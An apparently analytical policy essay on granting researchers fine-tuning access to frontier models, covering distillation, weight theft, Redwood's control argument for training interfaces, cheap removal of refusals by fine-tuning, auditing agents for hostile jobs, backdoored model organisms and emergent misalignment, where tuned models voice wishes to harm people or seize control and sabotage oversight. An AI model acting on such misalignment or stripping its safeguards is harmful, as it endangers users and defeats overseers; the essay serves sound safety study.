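At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Ten research accounts working at that rate for 90 days would collect about 770,000 exchanges, which is half a percent of Alibaba's total but almost twice Xiaomi's. Anthropic says its own research found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected could deliver significant gains. An applicant therefore can't resolve the concern just by limiting the request to ten accounts.

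The better argument is that a distiller doesn't need research access. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A company that can do this would gain little by planting someone in a university, waiting for a research agreement and then working under its real name with every request logged. Researchers' traffic also tends to look different from a distiller's. To test whether an auditor can find a hidden trigger, a team might put the same 500 questions to ten tuned versions of a model, five times each. The resulting 25,000 exchanges would make poor training data because most would be repetitive and they would come from models with a deliberate defect.

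Fine-tuning also does not hand the model to a thief, since the researcher sends examples to the developer and the developer keeps the fine-tuned model. But it could make the model's answers more valuable to copy, in at least two ways.

Developers hide or summarise the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because it is excellent training material. Distillers try to extract it by prompting. One laboratory tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Someone with unfiltered fine-tuning access might extract the reasoning more reliably by training the model to write it out in full in the visible answer. Anthropic doesn't discuss this possibility. A developer could test for it before giving access, and could also search the fine-tuning data for examples that teach this behaviour.

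Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable but gave up because the model's stronger protections spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Safeguards against misuse therefore seem to hinder copying too. A research version without them would be a better teacher in the subjects they cover, and a model distilled from it wouldn't inherit whatever protections remained.

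The risk also depends on which model the researchers get. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. A research account would be one of rather few ways for a rival to reach a model like that. The usual reply that rivals can buy the answers anyway therefore doesn't apply to it, though the reply holds almost completely for an older model on general sale.

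### Stealing the weight files

If someone steals the weight files, the developer can't monitor how they use the model or subject them to account checks, and no later ban or patch can undo the loss.

The leading companies are not well protected against the most capable thieves. In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND, an American research institute, has a five-level scale for how well a developer guards its weights. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at level 3 or just below. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither fully reaches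 level 3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating. But by Faisal's account, Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August *Risk Report* (2026), where it wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It considered sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, beyond what its safeguards could handle. It added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

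The risk of theft is a good reason not to send copies of the weights to universities, whose computers are probably easier to break into than Anthropic's. It is a much weaker reason to refuse outside researchers fine-tuning on the developer's own servers. A government's hackers can attack the company's network or recruit its staff without a research account, so turning researchers away would not prevent either.

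Hosted fine-tuning exposes the weights to some added risk. A machine that holds them has to read files written by an outside researcher, and may also have to run the researcher's code if it includes a reward or loss function. A flaw in the software that handles these files or code could give an attacker a way in. Ordinary services already carry this risk. Microsoft, for example, runs customers' Python graders but blocks their network access to limit the danger. The risk would be higher if engineers hurriedly built a system for one research team, since it would have had far less testing than a public service.

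### The argument from the Tinker interface

A developer's own staff may be a bigger danger to the weights than outsiders who train through an interface. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues for moving staff to such an interface too. Tinker is a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines.

Redwood's informed guess is that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier companies use scripts on machines that can read the weights. These researchers can save a copy of the weights, split it up and take the pieces out one at a time. They can also run the model without leaving a log of its outputs.

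Tinker takes away that access but leaves the researcher in charge of the method. The researcher asks the server to create an adapter on top of a model, then sends inputs together with a loss function of the researcher's own. The server runs the model, computes how the adapter should change and, on request, makes the change. The researcher can then sample answers and start again. This is enough for supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning, because the calculation splits neatly in two. Writing φ for the adapter's numbers and *z* for the model's output:

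$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial \phi}$$

The first factor depends only on the output and the researcher's loss function. The second depends on the weights, but it never has to leave the server. A developer could therefore let customers apply a custom loss to the model's outputs without releasing the weights, though no large developer offers this.

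Redwood thinks most research inside AI companies might not need direct access to powerful models' weights. The main exception is the study of a model's internal workings. Developers of new training methods can often use small models instead. If 10% of staff still needed the weights, the company could at least watch them more closely.

Redwood sees two remaining dangers. Researchers could try to hack the servers, though Redwood considers servers far easier to defend than weights that staff can read directly. Researchers could also use the interface to train a model for harmful purposes without the monitors noticing, and Redwood doesn't know whether anyone can reliably prevent that. This second danger doesn't involve theft and belongs with the risk of removing refusals.

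The argument warrants caution. Tinker's safe operation so far is weak evidence because it trains open-weight models, which anyone can download without breaking into a server. Redwood also discloses that Thinking Machines gave it early access in return for bug reports and permission to mention Redwood's name. Finally, Tinker lets users download their adapters, and a developer would have to disable this feature to hide a model's width.

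Redwood compares an interface with direct access for the same employees. Outside researchers start with no such access, so giving them even a good interface adds a little risk. A commenter on the forum post *Model access for third-parties* replies that the added risk could be small. The commenter says companies will increasingly want training interfaces that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's level of access, because they can't trust every employee. A company with such an interface could let in outsiders numbering, say, a fifth of the staff who use it without raising the actual risk much. The commenter admits that companies don't yet have a strong incentive to build interfaces fit for outsiders and that fine-tuning could still leak some secrets, so the argument works better as a forecast than as a description of what developers could offer now.

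An interface also can't ensure that only the right people use it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and closed the access that day.

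Nobody stole any weights, so the interface worked as Redwood would expect. But the monitoring failed for weeks, which is the best evidence for a developer that doubts whether logs and contracts are enough. The incident also shows that Anthropic already gives large numbers of outsiders access with some filters off when its business requires it. A handful of researchers, each with a key that works for one model and expires with the project, would be easier to monitor than those outsiders.

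### How much each route should weigh

Theft of the weights would do the most damage, and the risk of it fully justifies refusing to hand them over. That risk is a weak objection to training on the developer's own servers if a tested fine-tuning service already exists. It is a moderately strong objection if engineers would have to build that service for the model, or if outsiders' code would run close to the weights.

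Reconstruction of the weights is the weakest of the three concerns. The best published attack recovers a few percent of a small model's weights and a smaller share of a large one's, and a developer can withhold the numbers it relies on without disrupting most experiments. Requests for gradients or internal activations deserve closer scrutiny, because the main reason to think they are safe is that nobody has found a way to reconstruct weights from them.

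The evidence of real harm is strongest for distillation, but almost all of it concerns accounts that anyone with money or a stolen card could open, so it gives a developer little reason to refuse fine-tuning of a model on general sale. The developer has a fairly good reason to refuse when the applicant wants a model the public can't use, or wants the safeguards off in a field such as hacking, where safeguards seem to have kept a distiller away. Even then, the developer should first consider capping the number of answers or offering an older model.

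## Uncensored models

Removing a model's refusals takes little data and little money, and people have done it by accident while trying to make a better chatbot. A developer can therefore expect unrestricted fine-tuning to produce uncensored models. The added risk depends on which safeguards remain around the model and how much more capable it is than the uncensored models anyone can already download.

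### Why refusals come off so easily

A model learns most of what it knows during its initial training on raw text and learns to refuse requests only afterwards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour without removing its underlying abilities. For example, a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it.

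A toy case shows how a modest change can have a large effect. Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and let *s* be the gap between the scores it gives the two openings:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

At *s* = 4, the model refuses 98% of the time. If training lowers *s* by 2, it refuses 88% of the time, and if training lowers *s* by 6, it refuses 12%. Its knowledge of chemistry and code is the same in all three cases.

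Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on a few harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the share that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

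| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. On Llama-2, it took five weight updates, whereas safety training uses thousands or millions of examples. These figures are historical, since the OpenAI model and Llama-2 are long out of date and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem before publishing. Later tests, including those in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), found that commercial screening was still imperfect.

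The ten examples covered only a few subjects, yet the models then complied with requests in every category. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the same experiments, concludes that the training broadly removes the guardrails on harmful behaviour the models were already capable of, without adding any new harmful behaviour.

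### Losing refusals by accident

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and researchers use them to make models more useful. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training on them also weakens refusals. The model may forget how to refuse, because training changes the weights behind its refusals and the data contains no examples of refusing. Or being helpful may conflict with refusing harmful requests, so that training a model to be helpful about everything also makes it more helpful to criminals.

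Adding refusals to the training data helps, which fits both explanations. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 such examples into Alpaca, the share of harmful responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Using 1,000 brought no further gain. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, and safety declined more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others.

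When a developer sells fine-tuning on filtered data, some ordinary customers will unknowingly end up with partly uncensored models. The developer has therefore already accepted some of the risk it would cite against a researcher. Weakened refusals may do more harm in these commercial models than in research models. For example, a school that tunes a homework helper puts it in front of children, while a research team that expects weakened refusals usually has no public users.

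### What a provider can check

A provider that hosts the training can check the customer, the data, the tuned model and the way people use it, in that order.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers verify users' identities before giving them access to a version with reduced safeguards, and make it hard for one person to open several accounts. Developers can also review the intended use and require users to have good security. These checks suit researchers better than ordinary customers, because a university group has named members, a publication record and an institution that can discipline them.

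Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic scan of training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds such content above a set severity, the job fails before training begins. The customer learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing, but can't change the thresholds. The Forum also mentions milder responses, such as removing only the problematic examples or sending borderline cases to a person.

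OpenAI tests the fine-tuned model in 13 categories, from harassment to advice on illicit acts. If too many replies in any category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and names the category. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and keeps only the result of whether it is deployable. This protects the customer's data but leaves little to learn from afterwards.

A fixed threshold can miss gradual damage. If the limit were 10% harmful replies, a model that had risen from 2% to 8% would pass. The Forum therefore suggests testing before and after training, which would show the fourfold rise.

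Both companies' published categories mostly concern everyday harms. Neither list has an entry for biological weapons or hacking, though OpenAI's category for illicit acts could cover both. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the dangers developers worry about most.

The checks also seem to stop innocent work. On OpenAI's developer forum, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer who trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses reports that a dataset failed the checks after passing them earlier with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complains that OpenAI rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining why. Two complaints don't establish how often this happens, and OpenAI may have seen a problem in the data that its customers missed.

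A project that deliberately removes refusals should fail both the data scan and the model test. The developer can still run both checks, record the scores, and release the model to the team if the results match the team's stated plan.

While a model is in use, other models can screen its requests and answers, then block a reply, end a session or alert a person. Fine-tuning leaves these filters intact. Linear probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of problems, are less dependable after fine-tuning because they generally need retraining for each new version of a model.

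A fine-tuned model behind a good biology filter would give few dangerous answers about biology even if it never refused. A team requesting a model to study how refusals break down on fraud or hate speech can therefore leave the filter on. Only a team that wants to measure dangerous biological ability needs it turned off.

### An auditor for fine-tuning jobs

Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that examines both the training data and the tuned model. The agent is Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions and a set of tools, but no special training. It can read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file, and ask the original and tuned models the same question. It can also run code and a standard test of 330 harmful requests, which it can adapt to suspicious patterns in the data. The agent chooses the order of its checks, then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider sets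 the threshold for a flag.

Egler and colleagues tested it on eight hostile and five benign models, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. They chose hostile models that ordinary moderation of the training data would not catch. A detection rate is informative only when reported with the false alarm rate, because an auditor can catch every hostile job by flagging all jobs.

| Auditor | Caught at 0% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% |
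|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harm test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits and a reviewing agent, with data and questions only | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The auditor caught 56.2% of hostile fine-tuning jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate when it used all its tools. The standard test alone caught about a third as many, because some hostile models behave well until someone questions them in a particular way.

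The last row may be the most useful to a provider. A single auditor with those two tools caught almost nothing unless allowed some false alarms, but a reviewer comparing ten audits caught about half without any. A simple audit cost about $1, while the average tuning job in the study cost $120, so ten audits and a review would probably add only modestly to the bill.

At the 1% setting, the auditor still missed 43.8% of hostile jobs. It caught every type of hostile job at least occasionally, but did worst when the training data contained no visible clue. It also had trouble with accidental damage, and some of its false alarms were partly justified. For example, a model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. But the auditor also gave high scores to a model tuned on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical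 information.

The figures are rough. The 1% rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. It could also be lower for typical benign models, because Egler and colleagues deliberately made the benign set difficult. The auditor never sees how customers use the model after release, and a clever attacker might learn to mislead it, though the researchers' own attempts to distract it failed. Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a newer one might well do better.

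### How many flags someone has to read

Suppose a provider receives *N* jobs, of which *h* are hostile. If the auditor catches a share *d* of the hostile jobs and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the number of flags is:

$$\text{flags} = d\,h + f\,(N-h)$$

The table compares a hypothetical commercial service that runs 10,000 jobs, ten of them hostile, with a research programme of 50 vetted projects that run one job each. It uses the auditor's rates of 56.2% and 1%.

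| | 10,000 commercial jobs, 10 hostile | 50 research projects, none hostile | 50 research projects, 1 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 5.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 99.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flags to read | about 106 | 0 or 1 | about 1 |
| Hostile jobs missed | 4.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the commercial service, only about one flag in 19 is for a hostile job. The reviewer has to clear about 100 innocent customers to find five or six hostile ones, and another four or five hostile customers get their models without review. If the false-alarm rate were 5% and the detection rate 60.1%, there would be about 506 flags, and six of them would be correct.

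The estimate that the research programme would produce hardly any flags assumes that the projects look benign. The auditor judges the model without knowing the motive behind it. If all 50 teams had permission to remove refusals, the same detection rate would produce about 28 flags, and the real number would probably be higher because nobody would be hiding anything. These flags wouldn't help a reviewer tell an honest team from a dishonest one.

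With only 50 projects, however, someone can read every plan. At four hours each, that would take 200 hours, compared with 53 hours for 106 commercial flags at half an hour each. Research takes more of the developer's staff time per job, and a team that runs 20 jobs will need further checks that each one stays within its plan. But this way, someone has looked at every project before it starts. A dishonest applicant may still write a convincing plan, so someone also needs to read the logs.

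A developer that sells fine-tuning to thousands of customers cannot reasonably argue that research projects are too hard to police. It could instead argue that an approved research model would be more dangerous than anything those customers get, but whether that is true depends on what the model can do.

### How much harm the model adds

Marginal risk is the harm that access adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone who wants an uncensored model can download one. A misused closed model therefore adds only the difference:

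$$\Delta = H_{\text{closed, tuned}} - \max\left(H_{\text{open, tuned}},\; H_{\text{closed, as sold}}\right)$$

*H* is the harm a particular person could do with each model. Nobody can quantify it exactly, but the formula shows what to compare.

OpenAI trained harmful versions of gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to almost 0% with no loss of general ability. Then they trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests. They compared these versions with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model and with three open-weight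 Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than a version of o3 without refusals on one test and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the best open-weight model, though often by a small margin.

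Training gpt-oss on hacking barely improved its hacking ability. Every version scored below o3, and no model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level contest problems. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned versions did not reach "High" capability in biology or hacking. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

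Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so a tester who already has a model without refusals, as some of OpenAI's outside testers do, would gain less from further training. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's own training tools and a very large budget, and a university team with a small adapter and a few thousand examples would be unlikely to match their results.

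The study's results warrant caution. OpenAI was assessing its own product, which it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that better tools might have drawn out more ability. They also didn't give the rival models the same harmful training, which understates what those models could do and so overstates the risk gpt-oss added.

Their most important caution about marginal risk is that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the one before, can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step. So a developer should also ask how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

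### Stronger models in 2026

In mid-2025, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they tested fell well short of High capability in hacking. o3 refused only 0.7% of their hacking tasks, so removing its refusals would have barely improved its performance on them.

Anthropic and Google now keep some of their best models for approved users. In its retirement notice for GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview, OpenAI recommends the most capable cyber model available to the customer, so it evidently doesn't offer everyone the same one. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) cites OpenAI's warning that models able to reason over biological data could help people with minimal expertise create biological threats. These are the companies' own judgements, and they don't measure how large the added danger is.

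The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much an uncensored closed model would add to what criminals can already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at several months. On either estimate, open-weight models should by now have caught up with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose current versions date from 2024 and April 2025. An uncensored version of either would add almost nothing, so refusing to allow research fine-tuning on this ground would be hard to justify.

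A gap of several months matters a good deal for a closed model released this autumn, because an attacker could use that time to exploit software flaws before the software's owners found and fixed them. Public access to the same model wouldn't close that gap if the public version refuses such work or a filter blocks it.

Open-weight models' lag in a specific field can also differ from their general lag. Their developers can remove dangerous biology from the data before training, which may leave the models further behind in biology than in coding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes a 2025 study in which such filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than safeguards added after training did. Yet when OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues saw no clear drop in biological ability compared with o4-mini, a closed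 model trained without that cut. Thorough filtering probably works better than halving, but nobody can infer the size of the biology gap from a coding benchmark.

A developer can settle the question by comparing the refusal-free model the researchers want with the best fine-tuned open-weight model in the field it is concerned about. It may already have its own model's scores from safety tests. An applicant can ask for the result in general terms, such as whether an open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well.

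### Is a closed model with a fine-tuning API close to an open one?

Henderson and colleagues argue in their Stanford brief that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is "much closer" in risk to an open-weight model than policymakers assume. They had made the point slightly more mildly in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023). They reason that removing refusals took similar effort and money in the experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, and that no defence is foolproof.

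*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that removing safeguards is far cheaper when a model's weights are public, but the prices it cites don't establish that. One team spent up to $200 removing safeguards from a large Llama 2 model, whose weights are public, while Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 doing so on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those prices leave out the rejected jobs and banned accounts that an attacker on a closed service would also have to pay for.

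The same paper's other objection, that the removal is irreversible when weights are public, is much better. Once someone has an uncensored copy of Llama-2, Meta can't see what they do with it, slow them down or take it back. The provider of a closed model can log every request, keep its filters running, cap the number of answers and shut the model down when a project ends. In January, for example, OpenAI shut down all tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

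Henderson and colleagues partly concede this, writing that closed models may be better suited to future defences, with some loss of privacy if companies inspect all their customers' data. That loss is easier to accept in research, where a team can agree in advance to have its work logged and can leave personal data out.

Control after the fact is also limited. Deleting a model doesn't delete the answers people have already copied, and the contractors who accessed Anthropic's unfiltered models went unnoticed for weeks. If a closed model's filter misses a single dangerous answer, such as a working attack on a hospital's network, the model may be no safer than an open one in that case.

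The brief also compares two models of similar strength, which made sense in 2023. Today's strongest closed models may be able to help with attacks that no open-weight model can. If so, an uncensored version could do more harm in a month than an old Llama model does in years. A developer that lets researchers train such a model has reason to require live filters, daily log review and an early shutdown date. For GPT-4.1, the risk is too small to justify those precautions.

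## Models made misaligned by accident or for study

Unlike an uncensored model, which does harm when asked, a misaligned model can harm a user who asked for nothing harmful. For example, a programmer who asks for a working login page may get one that an attacker can break into. Refusal training and filters that screen requests give little protection in that case because the request is harmless. A developer may therefore worry about a research model even if it still refuses harmful requests.

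The two defects can occur separately. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had no training to refuse harmful requests. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The model scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it wasn't malicious in general. One kind of training can also cause both defects. Egler and colleagues included a model trained on insecure code in their auditing test, after confirming that it gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

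### Why researchers train models to misbehave

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a set of models may have missed a problem. To check whether the auditor can detect misalignment, researchers need a model they know is misaligned, and the surest way to get one is to train it. They call it a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

Anthropic has used a model made misaligned for study in an auditing game, in which investigators knew that something was wrong with the model and had to find its hidden objective. Egler and colleagues, inspired by the game, gave their auditor the harder job of deciding whether anything was wrong at all. A provider has to make the same decision about a customer's model.

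Some planted flaws show up in ordinary conversation. Others, called backdoors, appear only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger phrase. A backdoored model can pass the usual safety tests and then misbehave for anyone who knows the phrase, which makes it more useful for testing auditors and more worrying to a developer.

Researchers also want to know how misalignment arises by accident. To find out, they have to cause it repeatedly, changing the data a little each time. The most important discovery of this kind came from training that nobody expected to make a model malicious.

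### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the tuned model questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm or kill people, or a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

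The widely quoted figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the share was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was, though it also depends on the choice of questions.

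*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in two control conditions, training on secure code and training on insecure code that the data presented as educational. So flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to imitate an assistant who would add a flaw to someone's program without telling them, and that such an assistant would also give nasty answers to other questions.

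Betley and colleagues also made a backdoored version that writes insecure code only when the prompt contains a trigger. A general safety test does not detect this version's misalignment.

### Replications on open-weight models

The effect occurs in GPT-4o but is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, running everything twice with different random seeds.

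To measure misalignment, they gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to somebody who had betrayed them. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned, and the size of the effect is the gap between the two average scores:

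$$\Delta = \bar{S}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{S}_{\text{insecure}}$$

This comparison matters because almost any fine-tuning slightly weakens a model's alignment. Subtracting that general effect leaves the part caused by the insecure code.

| Model | Weights | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
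| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. This is weak evidence for a size threshold, especially since the equally large base version of DeepSeek showed a significant effect in only one run. Still, misalignment correlated with size across all 12 models. If that correlation holds for larger models, the strongest closed models are more at risk than the small models that university groups usually train. Developers can cite this as a reason for caution, but it also supports applicants who argue that a small open-weight model is not an adequate substitute.

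Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. The models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. The researchers had no such copies of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the original removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

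Careful customers can mostly avoid misaligning a model by accident if they think to test for it, but a company that tunes a model to draft contracts probably won't test how it answers questions about betrayal. Testing also doesn't reassure developers about a researcher who wants a misaligned model, because that researcher will keep training even if tests reveal misalignment.

### What OpenAI learned from it

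Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they're also harder for a provider to spot in a training file.

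Reinforcement fine-tuning had the same effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong answers. A reward is a single number with no malicious text to copy, so they suspect that the training strengthens something already in the model. Versions without refusal training became more misaligned than versions with it, but in supervised fine-tuning the difference was negligible.

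More realistic training caused less misalignment. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the starting model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent. The strongest effects come mostly from training on thousands of artificial examples that are all wrong in the same way, which few ordinary customers would upload by mistake.

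To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, each of which ideally matches one concept. One pattern became much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other patterns weaken during the same training, and that restoring some of them can also realign the model.

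The villain pattern sometimes rose before any misaligned answers appeared in tests, so a provider with access to its models' internals could monitor it during a customer's fine-tuning job. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0%. But that score covers only the test questions, and a backdoor they didn't trigger could survive the retraining.

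### From bad answers to harmful actions

In all these experiments, the models produced text and researchers scored it. Harmful advice, such as a recommendation to rob a bank, hurts nobody when only researchers read it. The danger grows when someone connects the model to tools that let it run programs, send messages or change files.

An agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools, may take hundreds of steps, and a small chance of harm at each one adds up. If each step carries an independent chance *p* of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is:

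$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.1%, a 50-step task goes wrong about 5% of the time and a 500-step task about 39% of the time. This calculation assumes that steps are independent, which real steps aren't. The 6% from Betley and colleagues' questions can't be used as *p* because it measures alarming answers to open questions, not alarming actions during a task. The studies of emergent misalignment described here don't include a figure for agents.

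A developer can't rule out tool use by keeping the model on its own servers, because a user's program can take the text the server returns and run it as a command on another machine. But the developer can require separate permission for tool use, which most work on emergent misalignment doesn't need, and check the logs for signs that a project approved only for questions and answers is running an agent.

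### What stays on the server

A fine-tuned model does nothing between requests. If the team finishes its paper and forgets to delete the model, the remaining risks are that someone steals the team's access key, or that a colleague mistakes the model for an ordinary one and builds something on it.

An early shutdown date addresses most of these risks, as long as it also covers checkpoints from earlier training epochs. The developer can also give the model a name that no one could mistake for a product's. Retraining the model on good examples is a poor substitute for deleting it, because a backdoor can hide misaligned behavior that remains.

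### Subliminal learning

Even after the developer deletes a model, its saved answers can pass on its traits to other models. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a form of this that they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats far more often than before.

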